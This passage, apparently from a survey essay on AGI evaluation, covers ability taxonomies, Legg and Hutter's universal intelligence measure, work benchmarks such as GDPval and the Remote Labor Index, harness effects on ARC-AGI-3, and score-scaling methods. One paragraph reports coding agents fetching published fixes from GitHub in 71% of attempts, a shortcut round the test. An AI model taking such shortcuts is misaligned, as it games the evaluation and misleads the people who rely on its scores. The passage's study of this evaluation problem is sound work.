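All these schemes describe people, and their groupings may not hold for machines. CHC theory groups two skills under the same ability because people who have more of one usually have more of the other. *A Definition of AGI* reports sub-scores that suggest a different pattern in AI systems. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes questions such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who can transcribe a lecture can nearly always hear a rhyme. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic but none for geometry. Two systems are far too few to establish how machine abilities group, but they show that a system's performance on one narrow skill can be a poor predictor of its performance on related skills.

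A psychologist can test a few narrow skills and make a reasonable guess about the rest of a broad ability, because data from thousands of people support the inference. Someone testing a machine may need a separate test for every narrow skill. Factor analysis also works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, even though a machine might lack it.

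Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems and that machines are likely to have processes people lack. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They treat this as an easier version of reading and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, since those may be peculiar to the human brain, and consider only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

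That suggests taxonomies of human abilities can reasonably define the standard a system has to meet, even if they describe its inner workings badly. To decide whether a machine matches people, a tester needs a list of what people can do, and it matters little whether the machine does those things by similar means. It is harder to predict what a low score in one faculty would mean in practice. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to think each of the ten faculties matters for real tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate this.

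### All computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) object to human-centred tests altogether. An intelligence test's result depends on which kinds of problem the designers included and how they weighted them, and those choices reflect the designers' culture and theories. Legg and Hutter instead propose the largest space they consider reasonable, which is every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate.

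An environment here is anything that sends an agent an observation and a reward at each step and receives an action in return. Legg and Hutter believe that almost any game, problem or test can take this form. In one of their examples, an agent guesses whether two tossed coins show zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

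They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the space *E*. The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* contains all the computable ones in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
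- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.
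- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The formula has the same structure as the sum of *w*(*t*) × *p*(*t*), with simplicity as the weight and expected reward as the measure of success.

Some weighting is unavoidable because nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average. The weight depends on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. For example, an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward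 whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

The measure produces sensible rankings in clear cases. Deep Blue has a high value only in chess, which takes a long program to describe and so has a small weight. A crude learner that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. An agent that also plans ahead does better still. In one example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only its next reward will normally stay at the bottom.

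Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is a definition, not a practical test. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so a real test could only approximate the score on a finite sample. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call building such a test "not straightforward". They built a prototype that tests agents on randomly generated programs, but they had to choose a particular programming language to generate them.

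That choice is a serious weakness. The complexity of an environment, *K*, depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. One machine can imitate another by running a translator program, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to *K*. But each bit added to *K* halves the environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of up to about a million.

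Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if its own assumptions use the same reference machine as the test. In one proof, they define an environment that gives zero reward forever if an agent starts with AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it has 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

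The same trick can give a poor agent a high score. For any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. That machine puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy and gives no reward after the first departure from it. Hutter, who co-proposed the measure, concludes with Leike that the score is "entirely subjective".

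Those reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. The proofs do not show that two ordinary programming languages would give such different results for real systems. But nobody has found an accepted definition of a natural machine. One attempt sought a long-run average over all machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, but no such average exists. One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The measure was meant to remove human judgment from the weights, but the weights still depend on someone's choice of machine.

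*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for the formula's weights. The weights also fit poorly with the usual meaning of AGI, because if chess is complex enough to count for little, a kitchen or a law office counts for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and they suggested that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high. A suite that has to show whether a system matches people can hardly use a scale on which the human score is unknown. It can still borrow the method of generating new environments by program, which gives testers a supply of tasks that no developer has seen.

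### Human work

Paid work is convenient to sample because government statisticians already publish lists of occupations, the tasks in each one, the number of people employed and their wages. A score on such a sample also has an obvious practical meaning.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, from such lists. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion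 a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of them. Other members of the occupation grade a result by comparing it with the professional's version without being told which is which, although they could sometimes recognize the model by its writing style. At launch Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged 47.6% of its products as good as the human ones or better. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

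*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, takes whole projects from the freelance market. The team first tried O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, but found it better suited to long-term occupations. They started instead from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly for $15 to $200 each, and added some projects from outside Upwork. The final 240 projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs and video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours, which is close to the average for a random sample of Upwork jobs.

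The main result is the automation rate, the percentage of projects in which human evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and think a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were elementary. About 18% of the submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

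The best rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Claude Fable 5 and reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.17% for the previous leader. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models, because Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the new models ran with stronger agent scaffolding.

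In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems seemed close to professional quality on one sample of paid computer work and almost useless on another. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of task in each. They say GDPval concentrates on activities common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, while freelance projects involve much more design, audio, video and three-dimensional work. The freelance projects also take longer. Both benchmarks measure something real, but "economically valuable work" describes the tasks too loosely to establish what a score means.

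The weights matter as well as the tasks, because they can change a ranking. GDPval uses output and wages only to choose occupations, then gives each one the same number of tasks, so occupations don't count according to their economic output as its name suggests. The Remote Labor Index has an alternative score that weights each project by the price the freelancer charged. At launch, Grok 4 was ahead of GPT-5 by number of projects (2.1% to 1.7%), but GPT-5 was ahead by value ($1,180 to $858, out of a possible $143,991). At such low rates, the order depends on one or two projects.

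The main objection to both samples is that the builders removed much of what makes work difficult. GDPval excludes physical labour and tasks that require conversation, private personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. It also puts the full context into the request, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or interaction with a client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take time to appear. Of Upwork's 64 categories, 43 were eligible and 23 are in the benchmark.

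Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a system could take over a whole digital profession. Most of the benchmarks' exclusions probably make AI systems look better than they would on the full range of work. One exception is the Remote Labor Index's exclusion of back-end programming, which its evaluators could not easily check on their web platform, because programming is one of the things current systems do best.

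Adding tasks can fix part of this. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations missing from GDPval, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers, for a combined total of 80. The new tasks take longer, with a median of 4.0 hours against 2.34 for GDPval's public set, and come with more source files. But the paper notes that GDPWorks is not weighted by GDP either, so the wider sample is still not proportional to the economy.

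Even a perfect sample of paid work would measure something different from human-level generality. No one person is an accountant, a nurse, a film editor and a lawyer, so a system that passed in every occupation would far exceed any individual. *A Definition of AGI* therefore separates human-level AI from "economy-level AI" and points out that narrow products such as the iPhone can also create billions of dollars in value. Paid work also excludes much of what people do for themselves and one another. However, Mazeika and colleagues argue that broad success at work would be good evidence of generality. The electronic calculator replaced people in one job but could not do the jobs they moved to next. A system that could do all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared.

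A suite can test both work and faculties. Burnell and colleagues consider them complementary, since tests of faculties help explain why a system fails and tests of work help predict its economic effects. In the freelance projects, for example, evaluators saw many failures in architecture, game development and web design, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute a good number of them to a system's inability to inspect its own visual work and correct the mistakes. A suite with both kinds of test could connect a low score for visual reasoning with the jobs a system can't do as a result.

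### The missing theory of tasks

Nobody has a list of tasks to sample at random, the way a pollster can draw names from an electoral roll. It is also unclear what should count as one task. Preparing a tax return could count as one task or as forty, and the choice changes how much tax work weighs in the total.

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argue that AI lacks the theory needed to solve this problem. An aeronautical engineer can vary the wind speed and measure the effect on an aircraft, because engineers know which quantities matter and how they are related. AI researchers have no such set of quantities for tasks. If a system plays a board game well but answers questions badly, they cannot say how different the two tasks are or which property of question answering causes the poor performance. The problem is harder for general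 systems, which have to handle tasks that nobody foresaw.

A task theory, as Thórisson and colleagues describe it, would let researchers compare very different tasks, divide them into parts, and estimate the time and energy they require. Researchers could also construct new tasks with chosen properties, such as a longer delay before feedback or a more limited view of the situation. The paper outlines how this might work for physical tasks, which can be measured in time, energy and space, but it does not supply a finished theory. A finished theory would let a builder describe a task space by its dimensions and check whether a suite includes tasks from every part of it. Thórisson and colleagues believe the choice of tasks remains ad hoc without one.

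The demand may be stricter than some suites need. Pollsters do well without a complete theory of voters because they select people at random. If researchers recorded what several thousand people did in a week and drew activities at random, in proportion to the time spent, they would have a representative sample of present human activity. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are not random in this sense, because their tasks came from professionals who offered their work and were then filtered. But even a random sample of what people do today would not show how well a system would do on tasks that do not exist yet, which a general system should be able to learn. To predict success on those tasks from a suite, its builder would need some account of how they resemble the old ones, and that part of the theory is missing.

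## Giving unlike tasks one interface

A suite is only useful if one system can take every task in it, but tasks such as a chess game, a spoken question and a software repair take very different forms. A chess player has to see a position, choose a legal move and wait for the reply while a clock runs. The question arrives as sound and needs a sentence in reply. The repair starts with a folder of thousands of files and requires changes to a few of them. A language model on its own takes in text, and often images or sound, and usually returns text. It cannot open a folder or move a chess piece, so the harness has to translate each task into a form the model accepts and turn its replies into moves, answers or edits. The translation can lose part of the task, and the harness can also add help that the task did not include.

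Benchmark builders have three main ways to give unlike tasks one interface, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose the task is a new arcade game in which the player must get a small figure across moving platforms without being told the rules. A person would learn them by watching the screen, trying the buttons and losing a few lives.

### Text questions

In 2018 researchers at Salesforce introduced the Natural Language Decathlon, or decaNLP, which put ten language tasks into one form: a context, a question and an answer. For sentiment analysis, the context was a film review and the question was whether the review was positive or negative. For translation, the context was an English sentence and the question asked for the German. A single network could then learn all ten tasks without a separate component for each. MMLU later used much the same form, and so do many current toolkits.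 *SciEvalKit* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents more than 15 science benchmarks as questions in text or in text with images, although for some of them it also runs the code that models write.

To turn the arcade game into text questions, the builder would describe a moment of play in words and ask which button to press. Such questions are easy to run and mark. But the system no longer has to work out which objects matter, because the builder has already chosen them for the description. It also has no time pressure. Worst of all, it cannot press a button to find out what the button does. The builder has to explain the rules or show a record of someone else's play, so the test no longer measures whether the system can explore. School mathematics loses very little in this form, which may be one reason suites contain so much of it.

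### Observation and action

Legg and Hutter's loop of observation and action also works as a practical interface. The best-known attempt to use it for everything is DeepMind's Gato (2022). A single network with one set of weights performed 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind's researchers converted words, pieces of images, joint positions and button presses into a single stream of numbers, and the network predicted the next number. Gato therefore did not need a separate copy of the network for each game, unlike the earlier Atari systems. But it learned its control tasks mostly by imitating recordings of expert play, so it had little need to explore. The researchers kept the network small, at about 1.2 billion parameters, so it could respond quickly enough to control the robot.

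A language model can use the same loop if the harness converts each observation into text and each reply into an action. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, works this way. Each observation is one or more 64-by-64 grids of coloured squares. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the model can reply in ordinary text that contains the name of an available action, or in a structured format with exactly one action. A click also needs two coordinates from 0 to 63.

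In this form the arcade game still requires exploration, and bad moves still have consequences, but there is usually no time pressure because the game waits for each reply. The builder could let the game run in real time, but then the score would partly measure the speed of the developer's servers. If the harness sends the screen as a grid of symbols, the model reads exact positions that a person has to judge by eye. The harness also determines how much the model can still see of its earlier observations and reasoning, which can affect the score more than anything else.

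### Adapters

Most current suites leave each benchmark in roughly its original form and use a piece of software called an adapter to connect it to a shared evaluation framework. In Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, an evaluation has a dataset, a solver that determines how the model works on each item, and a scorer. In Harbor, which grew out of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, each task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution.

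A shared framework reduces the connections needed between *m* benchmarks and *n* agents (harnesses that can run a model) from *m* × *n*, one for each pair, to *m* + *n*. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 80 benchmarks and 22 agents in May 2026, so about a hundred connections replace roughly 1,760.

For the arcade game, the instruction would be to finish the game, and it would include the command that presses a button. The environment would be an isolated computer with access to the game, the tests would check the last level reached, and the reference solution would be a recorded series of presses that wins. The system could explore, keep notes and write a program to plan its moves. It might also find the game's source code and learn the rules without playing, so the builder would have to run the game on another machine. Images can also be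 a problem, because Terminus-2, the harness that Shi and colleagues used for every model, works through typed commands and has no built-in tools for images or the web.

Adapters can also be faulty. When Shi and colleagues reviewed their hardest tasks, they found four from the GAIA2 benchmark in which the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the marking software was waiting for, so every attempt timed out, whatever the system did. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

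The usual check on an adapted benchmark is a parity experiment, in which the builder runs the same model and agent several times on the original and adapted versions and compares the scores. Shi and colleagues did this for their adapters. But a faithful copy of the questions can still be a different test. They turned the questions of Humanity's Last Exam into tasks in which the system can use tools and write files, so a score from that version should not be listed in the same column as a score from a model that answered unaided.

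### Whether to test the model or the whole system

A model evaluation tests the trained network with as little around it as possible. A system evaluation tests the network together with its instructions, tools, memory and any other AI systems it calls. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system. They point out that developers often do not disclose how their systems work internally, and that the parts may be hard to separate. A model-only score would also be a poor guide to how the whole system performs in use. The human brain has interconnected modules too, so modularity is no reason to treat machines differently.

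Burnell and colleagues concede that testing a model with a harness and tools has two drawbacks. First, testers would judge the same model more or less intelligent depending on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Second, tools can change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search.

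In early runs of their coding study, Liu and Han gave the systems web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. The same behaviour would be fine in a test of practical usefulness, because a programmer at work may reasonably look for an existing fix. The rule about tools must therefore depend on the ability each test is supposed to measure, and a single setting for a whole suite will be wrong for some of its tests.

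*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) takes a stricter view of the first drawback. People interpret the same score as measuring the model, progress on the benchmark, or the complete agent, and the paper accepts only the last interpretation as well defined. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's coding harness. This is less of a problem for a claim about AGI than it sounds, because the claim is about a system, but the tester has to name that system, including its harness, and can't credit the whole result to the model.

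### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize at first took almost the opposite position to DeepMind's. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, ruled out special harnesses for official scores because a future AGI should not need task-specific help from people. Its main evidence came from researchers who built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the help transferred, but unpredictably.

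The minimal harness itself had a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long session, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model supported the same conclusion.

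In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline results, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every provider. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

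| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

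The two headline figures come from different rows. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort on both sides and 80.5 points at low effort. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be chance.

The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it must record in visible notes anything it will need later. It is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model in the same harness. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays when it can keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as it does in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize mentions only memory management in this second harness, not game strategies, so the harness is unlike the special ones the foundation had objected to. It is also closer to the human players' conditions in one respect, because they could remember their reasoning between moves.

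ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That requirement is reasonable, but it makes note-taking part of the test. The shared interface probably doesn't suit every model equally either. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than it hurts a model that puts its plans in its visible replies.

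Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the apparent rate of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the news site's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still an enormous improvement in one generation, but it is smaller than the one widely quoted.

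### How large harness effects usually are

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, separates the effects with a simple formula. The score of model *m* in harness *h* on a given run is

*y* = *μ* + *α*(*m*) + *β*(*h*) + *γ*(*m*, *h*) + *ε*,

where the terms mean the following:

- *μ* is the average over all models and harnesses.
- *α*(*m*) is how far the model's own average lies above or below *μ*.
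- *β*(*h*) is the same for the harness.
- *γ*(*m*, *h*) is the interaction, the extra gain or loss when this model runs in this harness.
- *ε* is the variation between repeated runs.

On average, scores differ much less between harnesses than between models. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. OpenClaw, which some of the researchers maintain, scored highest among the harnesses, but by just a hundredth of a point. Shi and colleagues tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

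The interaction can be large even when *β* is small. In ShellBench, *μ* is 44.7, *α* for GPT-6 Astra is +17.8, and *β* for Claude Code is −1.8, so Astra would score 60.7% in Claude Code if there were no interaction. It scored 55.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from the developer of Claude Code, would score 60.0% by the same calculation, but it scored 63.0%. Astra beat Fable by about four points in a harness called Pi and lost to it by nearly eight in Claude Code, so the choice of harness may determine which model scores higher.

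One ShellBench task shows how scores can differ between harnesses without any difference in the ability the task seems to test. The system had to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that supported its choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they did not name the required files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts failed this way in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

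Some reported harness effects may be due to chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses and then repeated some runs. On 45 difficult repair tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of task outcomes, and so did repeating a run unchanged. There were exceptions, such as a Qwen model that scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on a larger set of tasks, apparently because some of its replies hit a length limit and the harness did not let it continue. It is also unclear whether stronger models depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models' scores varied less across seven harnesses on one measure of success, but not when only full marks counted.

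These modest effects are compatible with the large gap on ARC-AGI-3. The harnesses in the coding study were finished products that let a model build on its earlier steps, so swapping one for another changed little. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness removed most of the model's memory of its own reasoning, even though the games depend on learning over many moves. Choosing among good harnesses probably matters less than making sure the chosen one doesn't remove something the task needs.

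### Rules for a suite

People and machines should have the same tools. Burnell and colleagues treat this as the minimum for any human baseline, and ARC Prize gives its human players the same actions as the models and allows no extra tools unless it declares them. In a separate trial that allowed code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game, including one that predicted how patrols would move. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair comparison would need people who can program and have a computer.

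The tester should state the budget in advance, in time, money, number of actions and reasoning effort. ARC-AGI-3 stops a system after five times the median number of human actions on a level. ARC Prize's policy also caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more. The scores alone don't show that the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with roughly $13 for each game that a human tester attempted, before bonuses.

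A suite should report each system's score in a common harness and in the best harness available for that system. Shi and colleagues did this with Terminus-2 and the developers' own harnesses. On their 82 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 19.5% in the common harness and 28.0% in Codex, while the weaker GLM 5.2 did slightly better in the common harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. Each system's best harness has to stay the same across the whole suite. Otherwise, engineers could write a new harness for each benchmark, which would create the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues warned about.

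Evaluators also have to choose the best harness before running the scored tasks, because people can tune a harness to a test as easily as they can tune a model. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice after play on five games. In 27 attempts, the average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 on 20 games not used in the revisions, and the smaller gain could be chance. Their method might also meet Newell's condition, since no person rebuilds the system for the new task. But the harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect, so a single attempt would be weak evidence about a model.

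Testers should repeat some runs before they attribute a difference to the harness. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a real difference of about 12 points only half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points four times out of five.

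## Putting unlike scores on one scale

The same score can mean different things on different tests. Suppose a system scores 60% on both MMLU and SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists human scores of 34.5% for crowd workers on MMLU and 83.7% for nine people without special training on SimpleBench. The system would therefore be far ahead of ordinary people on MMLU but well behind them on SimpleBench.

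Equal gains can also mean different things. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of FrontierMath, whose main set had 300 problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means a model solved 60 more problems. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

Testers have four main ways to put scores from different tasks on a common scale. They can rescale each score between chance and a reference value, place it within a distribution of human scores, use an item response model to estimate the systems' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, or convert each score into the time people need for the same work.

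### Rescaling between chance and a reference score

The simplest conversion subtracts the score that a guesser would get and divides by the distance from there to a reference score:

*n* = (*s* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *s* is the system's score, *c* is the chance score and *r* is the reference, usually a perfect score or a human average. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. With a perfect score as the reference, 60% on MMLU becomes 47%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, 60% becomes 56%, and on a test of yes-or-no questions it becomes only 20%.

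Correcting for guessing is nearly always worthwhile, but a human reference score can distort the scale. DeepMind's 2015 Atari results were scaled so that random play scored 0% and a professional games tester scored 100%. The system scored about 2,500% on Video Pinball, where points are plentiful, and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before the first reward. The average of the two is about 1,250%, which hides the complete failure on Montezuma's Revenge.

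Some testers leave out the chance score and report only the improvement over a baseline. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents seven machine-learning programs to improve and averaged the relative gains, (*s* − *b*) / *b*, where *b* is the original program's score and *s* is the improved program's score. The image-classification program started at 34.3% accuracy, so a perfect score would be a gain of 192%. The program that predicts forest types started at 80.6%, so a perfect score would be a gain of only 24%. A perfect score on the first task would therefore add eight times as much to the average as one on the second.

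The result also depends on whether the tester records successes or errors. Raising the forest program's accuracy from 80.6% to 90.3% is a relative gain of 12%, but it also halves the error rate, from 19.4% to 9.7%. Kampa and colleagues score tasks measured in errors by the relative reduction, so the same change would have counted as 50% if the tester had recorded errors.

Rescaling scores does not correct for difficulty, even with carefully chosen reference points. A school arithmetic test and a research mathematics test may both require written answers, with a chance score near zero and a maximum of 100%. The formula then leaves a score of 60% at about 60% on both tests, even though the research test is much harder.

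### Placement within a human distribution

Comparison with people does take difficulty into account, because a hard test is usually hard for them too. The tester gives the same tasks to a reference group and calculates

*P* = (number of people who score below the system) / (number of people in the group).

Burnell and colleagues chose this measure for their cognitive profiles. It suits definitions of AGI that refer to a typical or median adult, since the median person is at 50% on every test. Intelligence tests also fit the percentiles to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a person who outscores 84% of the population has an IQ of 115.

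A percentile rank depends heavily on who is in the comparison group. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) rated an AI system, Agent K, on data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. Agent K came in the top 18% of 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. Among those with the site's rank of Master, it was only slightly above the median.

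Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that score below everyone in the human sample, or between systems that score above everyone. All three volunteers who took VPCT, a test of visual physics, scored 100%, so a system that scores 95% gets the same percentile as one that scores 10%. A system that already beats everyone stays at the 100th percentile however much it improves. Between these extremes, how much a gain in score raises the percentile depends on how people's scores cluster. If 80% of the group scored between 55 and 65 points, a ten-point gain could carry a system from the 10th percentile to the 90th, while the next ten points would barely raise it.

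The practical obstacle is that testing people is expensive. Few benchmarks have scores from a large, well-described group of people, and the groups differ from one benchmark to the next.

### An item response model

An item response model needs no human scores. Psychometricians developed the method for examinations in which different students answer different questions. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together, from the pattern of successes and failures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

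score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*b*) × (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))),

where the terms mean the following:

- *C*(*m*) is the capability of the model.
- *D*(*b*) is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability.
- *α*(*b*) is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means that a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

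A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, the other scores are as follows:

| Capability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

One unit of capability raises a score by 23 points in the middle of the curve but by only seven between 88% and 95%. A gain of a few points near the top or bottom therefore counts the same as a gain of many points in the middle, which is how the model handles the problem of unequal gains.

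An invented example shows how the model compares systems that have no test in common. Suppose that tests A and B both have a slope of 1 and that A has a difficulty of 0. Turning the formula round gives

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)).

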